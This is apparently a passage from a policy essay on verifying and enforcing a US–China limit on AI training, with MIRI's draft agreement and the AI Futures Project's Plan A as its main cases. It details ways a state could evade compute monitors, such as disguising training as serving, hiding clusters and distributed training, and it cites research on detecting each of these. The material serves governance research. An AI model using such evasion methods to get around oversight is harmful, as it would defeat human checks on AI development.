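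Leicht worries that politicians will act before anyone has a workable plan. They might shut down a company or two, ban new models outright, or order that all computing power be used to serve customers. He would prepare three kinds of limit and combine them in sequence: limits on inputs such as computing power, safety standards that developers must meet before going further, and direct limits on how much progress they may make in a given time. An improvised ban would be especially risky for a country acting alone, because it would quickly use up the country's lead and might include no plan for using the time or for resuming development.

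## Verifying limits on training between rival states

If the United States and China slowed down together, neither would have to use up its lead, but each would need to know that the other was keeping to the limit. Evaluators inside a company can rely on their own country's courts and fines, but inspectors in a rival state can't, because the government that runs the courts there may be helping its companies cheat.

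The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, has the most detailed plan for verifying such limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025) provides the full draft text of an agreement led by the two countries. The agreement is meant to halt dangerous AI development, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing models. It is stricter than a rate limit, but a rate limit between rivals would need most of the same checks.

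### Thresholds, clusters and deadlines

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training, above 10^23 FLOP, of a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |
| Other training runs above 10^22 FLOP | Only with written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training runs below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s | Only at a declared site that inspectors monitor |

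The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is about a third of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model and a five-hundredth of what xAI used for Grok 4. The 16-chip limit follows from this ceiling, because sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

The draft also restricts research, including research on much more efficient training, training outside monitored sites, and better AI chips. Officials would classify such research as either banned or controlled, and governments would monitor the controlled research. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but consider it unavoidable. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the cluster limit has to fall just as fast, and after three years it would be less than one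 H100.

Countries would have 120 days to register their clusters and move them to declared sites. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Finding the owners who don't report would take longer. The plan is to start monitoring every cluster above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. The largest sites come first because they are the most dangerous, are the easiest to find, and hold most of the chips.

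### If the ceiling could rise

Under the draft, a technical body can propose new thresholds, but either country can veto them, so the thresholds stay fixed unless both countries accept a change. A rate limit needs thresholds that rise by default, on a schedule written into the agreement, and a rule about who may stop the next increase. The starting point would matter as much as the rate. The 2023 schedule also started at the draft's threshold of 10^24 FLOP, and at that schedule's pace, another training run as large as Grok 4's would be more than 13 years away.

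Either country's inspectors could also refuse a particular training run, and the draft doesn't limit their reasons. This would do little harm during a halt. Under a rising ceiling, however, one country could refuse runs to delay its rival's legal training, so the agreement would have to list the grounds for refusal and set a deadline for inspectors to respond.

A higher ceiling would make hidden sites easier to find, because a cheat would need more chips to exceed it. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in two years takes 16 H100s, while reaching 10^26 in the same time takes 1,600. With a ceiling of 10^26, inspectors could therefore worry less about clusters of a few hundred chips.

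Declared sites would be harder to check than during a halt, when inspectors at most sites only have to establish that nobody is training a large model. Under a rising ceiling, developers would be training large models legally at many sites, and inspectors would have to determine whether a run stopped at 9×10^25 FLOP or continued to 1.2×10^26.

Negotiators would also have to decide whether to keep the ban on research. If they kept it, developers would train larger models with old methods, and the schedule would control the pace fairly well. If they dropped it, better methods would add to every scheduled increase, and a small hidden cluster could train a more dangerous model each year.

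### Counting chips from the factory onward

Inspectors would track memory and processor chips from the factory through packaging, testing and assembly, and confirm their arrival at a declared data centre. A broken chip would stay in the inventory until officials certified its destruction.

Monitoring chip production is practical because few companies are involved. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, two or three companies dominate the memory market, and ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that the best factories need. The main exception is China's own chip industry, where foreign inspectors would also depend most on Chinese cooperation.

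Chip tracking shows how many new chips exist and where they should be, but it is much less useful for chips sold before the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests comparing chip makers' production and sales records with the chips at declared sites. The comparison would have to be very accurate, because a 1% error in counting five million chips could leave a country with 50,000 chips that nobody could account for.

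### Looking for undeclared sites

An H100 draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts, not counting cooling. A site that size has a substation and gives off a lot of heat, and satellites can detect both. But satellites show only that a building uses a lot of power. Aluminium smelters and desalination plants do too, so inspectors would have to visit those as well, in case someone had converted one into a data centre.

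Intelligence agencies can probably already find sites with 10,000 chips. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether agencies can find sites with 1,000, and think that finding sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. For small sites, authorities would rely more on sales records, informers, and interviews with the technicians who build and cool data centres. Countries would have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

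The draft lets the United States and China each block inspections of suspicious sites on their own territory, which is a serious flaw. A country must grant access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only after the agreement's Executive Council approves the inspection by consensus, and the council's initial members are those two countries. A refusal would look suspicious, but it would keep the inspectors out. An agreement between rivals should at least deny the country under suspicion a vote on the inspection.

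### How long 10,000 hidden chips would need

Suppose a country hides 10,000 H100s and wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold for a frontier model. Scher and colleagues put an H100's top speed at 9.9×10^14 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. With less precise 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast. They assume 8-bit training at 50% of top speed, so

10,000 × 1.98×10^15 × 0.5 = 9.9×10^18 operations per second

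10^26 ÷ 9.9×10^18 ≈ 1.01×10^7 seconds, or about 117 days.

They call these assumptions "realistic but optimistic". With 16-bit numbers and 40% of top speed, the run would take 292 days. The run would therefore take between four and ten months.

| Hidden H100s | Power for the chips alone | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11 kW | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | 70 kW | 117 days | 32 years |
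| 1,000 | 0.7 MW | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 3 hours | 12 days |

With today's methods, a site large enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in a useful time is hard to hide. A site with 10,000 chips is the difficult case, because inspectors would have only a few months to find it. That seems feasible if agencies are already looking and the host country can't block a visit.

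Better algorithms would shorten these times. If they made training three times as efficient each year, then after two years the same 10,000 chips could train a model that matches the original in 13 days, and 1,000 chips could do so in about four months.

### Telling training from serving

After inspectors locate the chips, they still have to find out what the chips are being used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats these as separate problems.

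Network traffic can help inspectors tell whether chips are training a model or serving users. When thousands of chips train a model together, each works on its own share of the data, and then they exchange updates to the weights before the next step. When chips serve users, separate copies of the model answer separate requests and exchange little data. A device on the cables between servers can measure how much data passes and when, without reading it. Heavy, regular exchanges across the whole site suggest training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes such network taps among its layers of verification. But inspectors would have to be sure that they had tapped every cable and that the operator hadn't tampered with the taps.

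Most of the recent test results come from measuring electricity. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second samples of training, serving and non-AI work. Their software told the three apart with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it hadn't encountered.

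They then disguised training as serving in four ways, which slowed the training by 28–69%. The software caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, although it had not seen the disguise it was being tested on before. It caught the fourth, in which the operator mixed small training updates into ordinary serving, only 48–88% of the time. An extra rule that looks for a brief dip in power raised this to at least 98%. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) considers a similar case, in which the operator hides episodes of training inside work declared as serving.

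*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes a single power meter for a whole facility, which would mean much less equipment to install and guard than a probe on every chip. During training, the chips alternate about once a second between heavy computing and exchanging results, which uses less power, so the building's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. In simulations, five minutes of readings were enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

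The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods. A full day of readings was still enough to detect at least 87% of runs disguised this way, and in small experiments the disguise required 93–267% more compute for the same result. The false-alarm rate for a full day was 0.1%, so inspectors watching 1,000 sites would have to investigate about one false alarm a day. Other equipment with a rhythm similar to that of training would cause more false alarms.

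The meters are ordinary technology, but the detection methods aren't ready for use in an agreement. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip, and Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power readings. A pilot at a few working data centres would be the obvious next step.

### Re-running samples of logged work

Inspectors can test whether an operator's log is true by repeating some of the computation it records. The operator logs the code, data and starting weights of every job and saves intermediate results. Inspectors then choose segments at random, run them again on computers that both countries trust, and compare the results with the saved ones. If 1% of the segments in the log are false, re-running 300 randomly chosen segments has a 95% chance of exposing at least one false segment.

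A match shows that the job in the log produces the result in the log. It doesn't show that the chips did nothing else, so inspectors also have to account for all the chips' running time. The method works with existing chips, but the two countries would have to agree in advance how closely results must match, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware.

### Chips that report on themselves

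Future chips could do much of this automatically. A chip could keep a signed record of how much it had computed, or stop working unless both governments renewed its licence. A server at a known location could also check roughly where the chip was by sending it a coded signal and timing the reply. Since nothing travels faster than light, a chip whose reply arrives within a millisecond can be at most 150 km from the server.

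Current chips can't do this securely enough. They report their power use and temperature, but the operator's software reads those figures and can forge them or replay old ones. Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop chips that could withstand a state secretly trying to break the protections. They hope that refitting existing chips would then take another year or two.

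Experts disagree widely even about this. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". An agreement that had to start soon would therefore need people on site.

### Data centres that can only serve

Another option is to refit a data centre so that training there is impractical. Technicians would replace the fast connections between groups of chips with slow ones. Each group could still run models for users, but the groups couldn't exchange updates fast enough to train a large model by the usual methods. Inspectors could check the cables by eye and seal them without reading anyone's data. Governments could probably introduce this sooner than any other check at declared sites.

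Limiting cable speeds is less secure than it looks, because researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models training over ordinary internet connections, which are thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre, and finds it feasible for large models, though less efficient. Slow cables would therefore make training more expensive but not prevent it, and inspectors would still need power meters or samples of the computing work.

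A refitted site could also help develop AI by running thousands of copies of an existing model that write code and design experiments for a laboratory elsewhere. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models weren't obviously capable enough for this to matter much. It matters a great deal now that Anthropic's models write most of the company's code. To rule it out, inspectors would have to find out what the models were working on, which is much harder than finding out whether anyone is training them.

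### What inspectors can't yet verify

Research on a few chips may be the biggest gap in verification. About half of the pretraining improvements that Barnett examined needed no more than eight H100s, and the draft's limit for an unmonitored cluster is 16. Satellites and power meters can't detect research on this scale, so inspectors would have to monitor people instead.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps only hundreds are critical to frontier development. Officials could interview them, track where they work, and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. This might expose a large secret programme, but Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers using common hardware could escape notice.

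The draft does provide an indirect check. Officials can test the models that developers train legally with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP. If those models improve from year to year at the same compute, someone is finding better methods despite the ban. These tests wouldn't catch a country that kept its discoveries for a secret project.

Training spread over many sites is another gap. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each would have 100,000 chips in total, but each site would be smaller than those agencies can easily find. The draft counts chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, so this would be illegal, but inspectors would first have to discover that the sites were connected. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares splitting training across sites to splitting bank deposits to stay below the reporting limit for money laundering. It warns that large training runs could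 stop being physically detectable within a decade if methods for training across sites keep improving.

Rahman, who also works at MIRI, is more optimistic about countermeasures. Spreading out the work wastes computing power, so a cheater needs more chips in total, and a good chip registry would show more of them missing. Rahman would also limit the memory of unregistered clusters, because a large model has to fit in memory while it trains. Barnett suggests the same limit and, if that fails, a smaller maximum size for unmonitored clusters, though this would require more intrusive tracking. Rahman expects little from monitoring internet traffic, since most of it is encrypted and spread-out training needs only a modest volume.

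The size of this threat is uncertain because Rahman's model extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of an AI model training in parallel to cases with up to 250 times as many. The conclusion that developers could get past the lower thresholds this way is much more certain than the estimates for the largest models.

Reinforcement learning is hard to detect because it looks much like serving users, which also makes a research cap hard to check. Gargiulo and Kulp's training samples didn't include reinforcement learning. The closest case they tried, small updates mixed into serving, was the hardest for their software to detect.

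The draft's limit on further training is so low that it makes the problem worse. At the speed in the example above, 10,000 H100s would use up the 10^23 FLOP allowance in less than three hours, which is about 0.13% of the site's running time between two updates of the chip register. The 6% error that Dean and Larsen expect from a good company audit could hide about 46 times the limit. Reinforcement learning usually runs less efficiently than the example assumes, so the real run would take longer, but inspectors would still be looking for a tiny share of the site's work.

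Inspectors could instead check that the weights on a serving site never change. This would stop a company from updating its model there, but the company could save the model's successful attempts and train on them somewhere else. The check works only if inspectors also control what data leaves the site.

### Secrecy and privacy

Governments and companies will object that inspectors could also be spies. The draft gives officials access to all the code and training data before any training run above 10^22 FLOP. They would work under supervision, the site would log what they looked at, and they couldn't take away any storage devices, but an expert could still remember a good idea.

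This might be tolerable during a halt, since developers could use only techniques from an approved list. Under a rising ceiling, companies would presumably want to use new methods, and they would have to reveal those methods to a rival to get them approved. A rate limit would therefore need to protect secrets better than the draft does.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes several technical answers:

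- With confidential computing, a feature of the newest chips, two parties can run an agreed test on a private model and see only the result. It is available now, but it probably wouldn't withstand every attack by a state.
- Sealed meters can report power use and network activity without revealing the calculation itself.
- Both countries could build and guard a neutral data centre for the most sensitive work, which would also be a natural place to re-run samples.

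Even a power meter can reveal too much if it takes readings often enough. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and weights. A slow meter for the whole building reduces this risk, and a cautious government would probably accept it more readily than a probe on every chip.

Military data centres are harder to verify. The draft would give foreign inspectors less access to sensitive sites and rely more on automatic checks there. Some such concession is probably necessary to get an agreement, but it would give a government that wanted to cheat a strong reason to do so at a military site.

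A commentary in AI Frontiers argues that countries don't have to solve these problems first. It proposes that inspectors from the US and China work inside the other country's AI companies, much as embedded evaluators do at Anthropic, and read messages, code and computing logs. The Soviet and American governments let each other's inspectors into military bases, and the commentary argues that a state could easily steal AI companies' secrets anyway.

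The historical comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks rivals would never allow such access. The argument about theft is weaker because it describes companies with poor security, and under most plans for a slowdown, companies would use the time to improve their security. If they succeeded, the inspectors would become the easiest way to steal from them. Inspectors inside known companies also can't detect a secret project elsewhere, so this approach still depends on counting chips.

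Inspections also pose risks to the people inspected. Re-running samples of serving work raises the same privacy problem as company audits, and a register of AI researchers and their jobs would be useful to an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger and suggest narrow powers, openness and control by several countries. They would also let officials from a researcher's own country sit in on interviews, to prevent misconduct by the foreign inspectors. But few people would reveal a secret government project in front of that government's officials.

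## A US–China agreement with penalties for breaking it

Inspectors can find out that a country has broken a limit, but they can't make it stop. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is the most detailed design for a lasting limit with a penalty. It is a year-by-year story about what the United States and China should do, with long supplements on the details. In the story, an agreement between the two countries delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

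The Project calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. Its authors put the chance that anything like it will happen at 5–20%, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with the Project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo. Even if governments adopted the plan, Kokotajlo would expect roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

### A ceiling that both countries raise together

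Plan A would forbid rapid intelligence explosions and let AI improve each year at closer to its historical pace. Both countries would declare their AI chips and keep them in data centres that the other side can inspect. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, describes a ceiling on capabilities that both countries would raise at the same time and rate. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would go on training models in the inspected data centres, under that ceiling. The two countries would stop raising it in the mid-2030s, once models matched the best human experts. Huge numbers of those models would then work on alignment, and the pause could continue for as long as that work took.

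Regulators would mostly hold back new algorithms and let companies improve their models with more computing power. The 2023 schedule did the opposite, limiting the size of training runs but not algorithms. Kokotajlo thinks a bigger version of a familiar model is only slightly riskier, whereas a new design may break the methods people use to align and monitor models. With plenty of chips, companies could also use a safer method that needs ten times as much computing power.

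Algorithmic progress is hard to slow, though. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that regulators could slow it by more than a factor of two. In the commenter's example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset, and its model seems subtly smarter. By the time an American agency with 200 staff gets anywhere with the Indian regulators, European and American companies have probably copied the method. The improvement isn't worth a diplomatic fight, so everyone keeps it. A company that splits an upgrade into small steps exploits the same weakness, and under this agreement whole countries could do so.

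Alexander also gives reasons not to go too slowly. Arms agreements tend to collapse, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in 2026. The Project estimates that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips, which a secret program could use. Eventually, better chips and algorithms will let someone train a dangerous model on equipment too small to police.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* reports the Project's estimate that ten times as much computing makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By that estimate, if all the chips together needed one year, the hidden 1.5% would need roughly 19 years, which fits Alexander's figure of more than a decade. Stolen or published research would shorten that time. Kokotajlo answers that governments could let the declared projects speed up if they suspected a secret one, so the permitted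 pace has a lower limit as well as an upper one.

### Who decides how fast to go

Under Plan A, each government would regulate its own companies and could see what the other governments' companies were doing. There would be no world regulator. The member governments, which the scenario calls the Consortium, would have to agree on a schedule for capabilities and on which methods to ban.

In the scenario's main example, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 with continual learning, which lets a model pick up skills while people use it. That would undermine safety cases, because testers examine a model before its release. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American ones want a ban, and the dispute reaches the two presidents. They bargain and threaten until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban if the United States adopts it too. In general, the Consortium bans what most nations consider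 unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique from a personal blog, objects that the deal is incomplete because Plan A would let each country cripple the other's economy but has no procedure for settling a disagreement before that point. Agreements normally narrow what the parties can fight about, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedures are meant to do. The critic doubts that the omission was an oversight, since any tie-breaking rule that suited Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing. There is also little reason to expect a contest of strength to produce wise decisions.

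A co-author of the plan replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly accept a better procedure. The co-author also thinks that even unstructured bargaining would be a big improvement on the present if everyone can see the research. The critic answered that governments might refuse to sign without a procedure.

The comparison with an open race is probably right. But a rate limit needs a procedure more than a ban does, because somebody has to approve every increase. Suppose the ceiling is 200 on the Epoch index, and the United States wants to raise it by 10 points next year while China wants 4. If the ceiling stays the same unless both agree to raise it, as in MIRI's draft, the United States will probably have to settle for 4. If it rises by 10 points unless both agree to slow down, China will have to accept 10. Negotiators would therefore set much of the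 pace by choosing the default.

### Why the research would be public

Under what the Project calls total research transparency, companies would publish nearly everything that happens in the data centres where they develop models, including code, training methods and experiments, but would keep the model weights and some of the training data secret. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, one of the supplements, would also let anyone buy computing in these centres and run experiments on the latest models. Separate data centres would serve customers.

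Publication helps to enforce the limit. A company that wanted to disguise a forbidden training run would have to fool every rival and academic who might read its logs, not just a small team of auditors. Kokotajlo adds that a company audited once a month can misbehave between visits. Companies would also have less reason to race for better algorithms if their competitors could use each discovery immediately. Regulators judging whether a higher ceiling was safe could hear from experts who don't work for the company that wants it.

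The incentive to race would remain, because a company could still profit from being first. According to a commenter on the Project's announcement, co-author Romeo Dean has conceded that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation. Publishing research also helps secret projects. The supplement guesses that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47% if companies released only redacted reports, and 14% if researchers had to stay inside sealed sites. It accepts the extra leakage on the grounds that bad regulation is a greater worry than secret projects.

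To protect the weights, the supplement would limit the data leaving a research centre to about one megabyte a second. Alexander writes that copying the weights over the network would then take decades. But a thief using the whole connection could copy one terabyte, about the size of today's top open models, in about 12 days. Copying would take 20 years only if models became hundreds of times larger, at about 600 terabytes, or if the thief could use only a small share of the connection.

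According to the supplement, leading companies and much of the US government would probably dislike all this. A METR employee writes in *Total research transparency would be nice* that outside auditors could achieve a lot with a more limited system, but that anything less than full transparency would make it harder to know whether to trust the models.

The critic also objected on privacy grounds that the plan would cap fully private use of AI at the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide, so governments could monitor nearly all other use. The plan's author replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share, and that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives.

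Published algorithms and a slower frontier would also let other developers catch up. Kokotajlo wants this because he fears that a few executives, or one president, could control all the most capable AI. In the scenario, the US share of the world's AI computing falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20% and everyone else's from 12% to 45%. It would be hard for any one developer to gain a large lead, but many more developers could start a race if the agreement collapsed.

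### Destroying the chips built under the deal

The longer an agreement lets chips accumulate, the more dangerous its collapse becomes. In Kokotajlo's example, a country that raced in 2029 could reach superintelligence in a year, but by 2033, with far more chips, it might need only a month. The plan addresses this with "mutually assured compute destruction": if the deal breaks down, each side can destroy the chips the other has added since the deal began.

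Under the plan, new chips would stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. In case somebody found a way around the codes, each country would also build its new data centres in a third country within reach of its rival's troops. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. The rival's troops could then seize or destroy the chips, which would be much less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at sites near Washington or Beijing.

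A country that wanted to race would have to finish before its rival noticed, or continue with roughly the computing power it had before the deal. Destroying the chips would probably provoke retaliation, so both sides would lose a great deal. Kokotajlo wants these losses to be large, because otherwise governments might threaten to destroy chips in a dispute over tariffs.

Finding host countries may be difficult. In Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one critic can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres. Kokotajlo replies that the countries named are only examples, and that other countries would welcome the money and influence.

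The penalty resembles "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) in which rivals respond to a state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, such as a cyberattack or a strike on its data centres. Both ideas place data centres away from cities to reduce the risk of war. But sabotage needs no treaty, so each state would decide for itself, based on what its spies could learn, when a rival had gone too far. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* explains that supporters predict states will do this anyway and argue that governments should encourage it, because it would slow everyone down. It might, but without an agreed pace, a developer couldn't know how much progress would provoke an attack. Plan A would let both sides see the research and negotiate a ceiling before anyone imposed the penalty.

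### Would a collapsed deal be worse than no deal?

In the Forethought article, Tom Davidson compares the accumulated chips to dry tinder. In the scenario, the world's AI computing grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, one that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A country that broke the deal could also immediately use all the published methods that regulators had banned.

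A reply to *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* on the forum LessWrong points out that more chips can't speed up everything. If an experiment takes a week to give a result, researchers have to wait that week no matter how many chips they own. The last column of the table assumes that a tenth of the year's work can't go any faster.

| Year the deal collapses | Computing compared with 2030 | Length of a one-year explosion | Length if a tenth of the work can't go faster |
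|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 50 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 37 days |

On that assumption, waiting from 2033 to 2040 makes much less difference than Davidson's figures suggest. But 37 days is still very little time for a rival to detect the race and agree on a response.

For the penalty to work, a country has to detect the breach within days, destroy the other side's chips before that side can defend them or copy its new model elsewhere, and be willing to carry out the attack. Davidson worries most that countries wouldn't be willing. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to fire first. By the same logic, neither side would want to destroy the other's chips first, so the country that broke the deal would go unpunished.

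Suppose China could prevent an AI catastrophe by destroying American data centres, but would lose its own new ones as a result. If it considers the catastrophe ten times as bad as that loss, it should act when it thinks an American race has more than a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If its economy comes to depend twice as much on its data centres, the threshold rises to 20%, so the threat becomes less credible as AI becomes more valuable. Davidson adds that the penalty would also have to cover chip factories and robots, which could otherwise rebuild the data centres quickly, and that by then the factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy.

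The two countries would also lose different amounts of computing. The penalty would leave each with about as much as it had before the deal, so China would go from more than half as much as the United States to a tenth as much. That makes a Chinese threat to trigger the penalty less believable than an American one. It might even tempt a US president to look for an excuse to trigger it, since destroying the new chips would restore most of America's lead. The critic of the plan's procedures similarly argues that whichever country depends less on chips could gain from triggering the penalty. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts would probably disagree about whether a training run was dangerous, so a false accusation would be hard to disprove.

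Davidson suggests that very reliable AI systems could carry out the penalty without human approval. This would make the threat credible, but a mistake would be disastrous, and even good power-meter tests give some false alarms.

Kokotajlo concedes much of this. He thinks that if a new president let American companies race, and other countries were only moderately afraid, those countries might leave the chips alone and hope for the best. He still considers that better than today's course, because everyone would have had several more years to prepare. This argument is persuasive if researchers use the years well. Davidson would reply that a slower explosion might have given them more time when they needed it most.

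Davidson would instead start by banning new chip factories and data centres and letting algorithms improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if this turned out to be a mistake, but they would hate to destroy chips they already had. Kokotajlo calls this "very reasonable" and would be happy with it, but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Better algorithms would also be more useful to a secret project. Neither adding chips nor improving algorithms is fully reversible, which is a reason to slow both. If the world's AI computing only doubled each year from 2030, it would be eight times as large by 2033, and by the Project's rule an intelligence explosion would be about four times faster rather than 25 times.

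The commenter who gave the example of the Indian company would go further and dismantle the supply chain for advanced chips, which might then take 10 to 20 years to rebuild. One of the plan's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter much more if nobody else had many.

Davidson also worries that Plan A would help China catch up in chips and algorithms, which would leave it in a stronger position if the deal failed. He is still sympathetic to the plan overall, and thinks it reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance.

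### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

Official diplomacy is at a much earlier stage. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

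US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement after the talks included this, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026). Even if it were put in writing, the agreement would restrict how armies use AI, not how quickly companies develop it.

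The two governments haven't announced a limit on training or internal use, a trigger, a schedule or a penalty. The incident channel is the closest they have to a means of verification. If an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other, officials could use the channel to ask what had happened and perhaps avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. But the government being asked could answer however it liked, because the other has no inspectors or chip register it could use to check the answer.

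Plan A lacks a way for officials to handle a dispute like the one over continual learning before it reaches the two presidents. Officials who meet regularly in the talks could still work one out. They could start with modest questions, such as which incidents each side must report and how soon.

It is uncertain whether either government will want to go further. The critic doubts that China, which leads in batteries, robots and many other industries, will believe it needs an extremely intrusive treaty to avoid falling behind in AI. The plan's author replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want the deal.

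Kokotajlo now thinks the plan should have called for the United States to regulate its own companies first and negotiate with China only if China raced ahead. As a first step, he suggests that frontier companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and training, which he guesses would slow progress by 25–50%. The United States could do this without China's consent, and its negotiators would then have a working limit to offer China.
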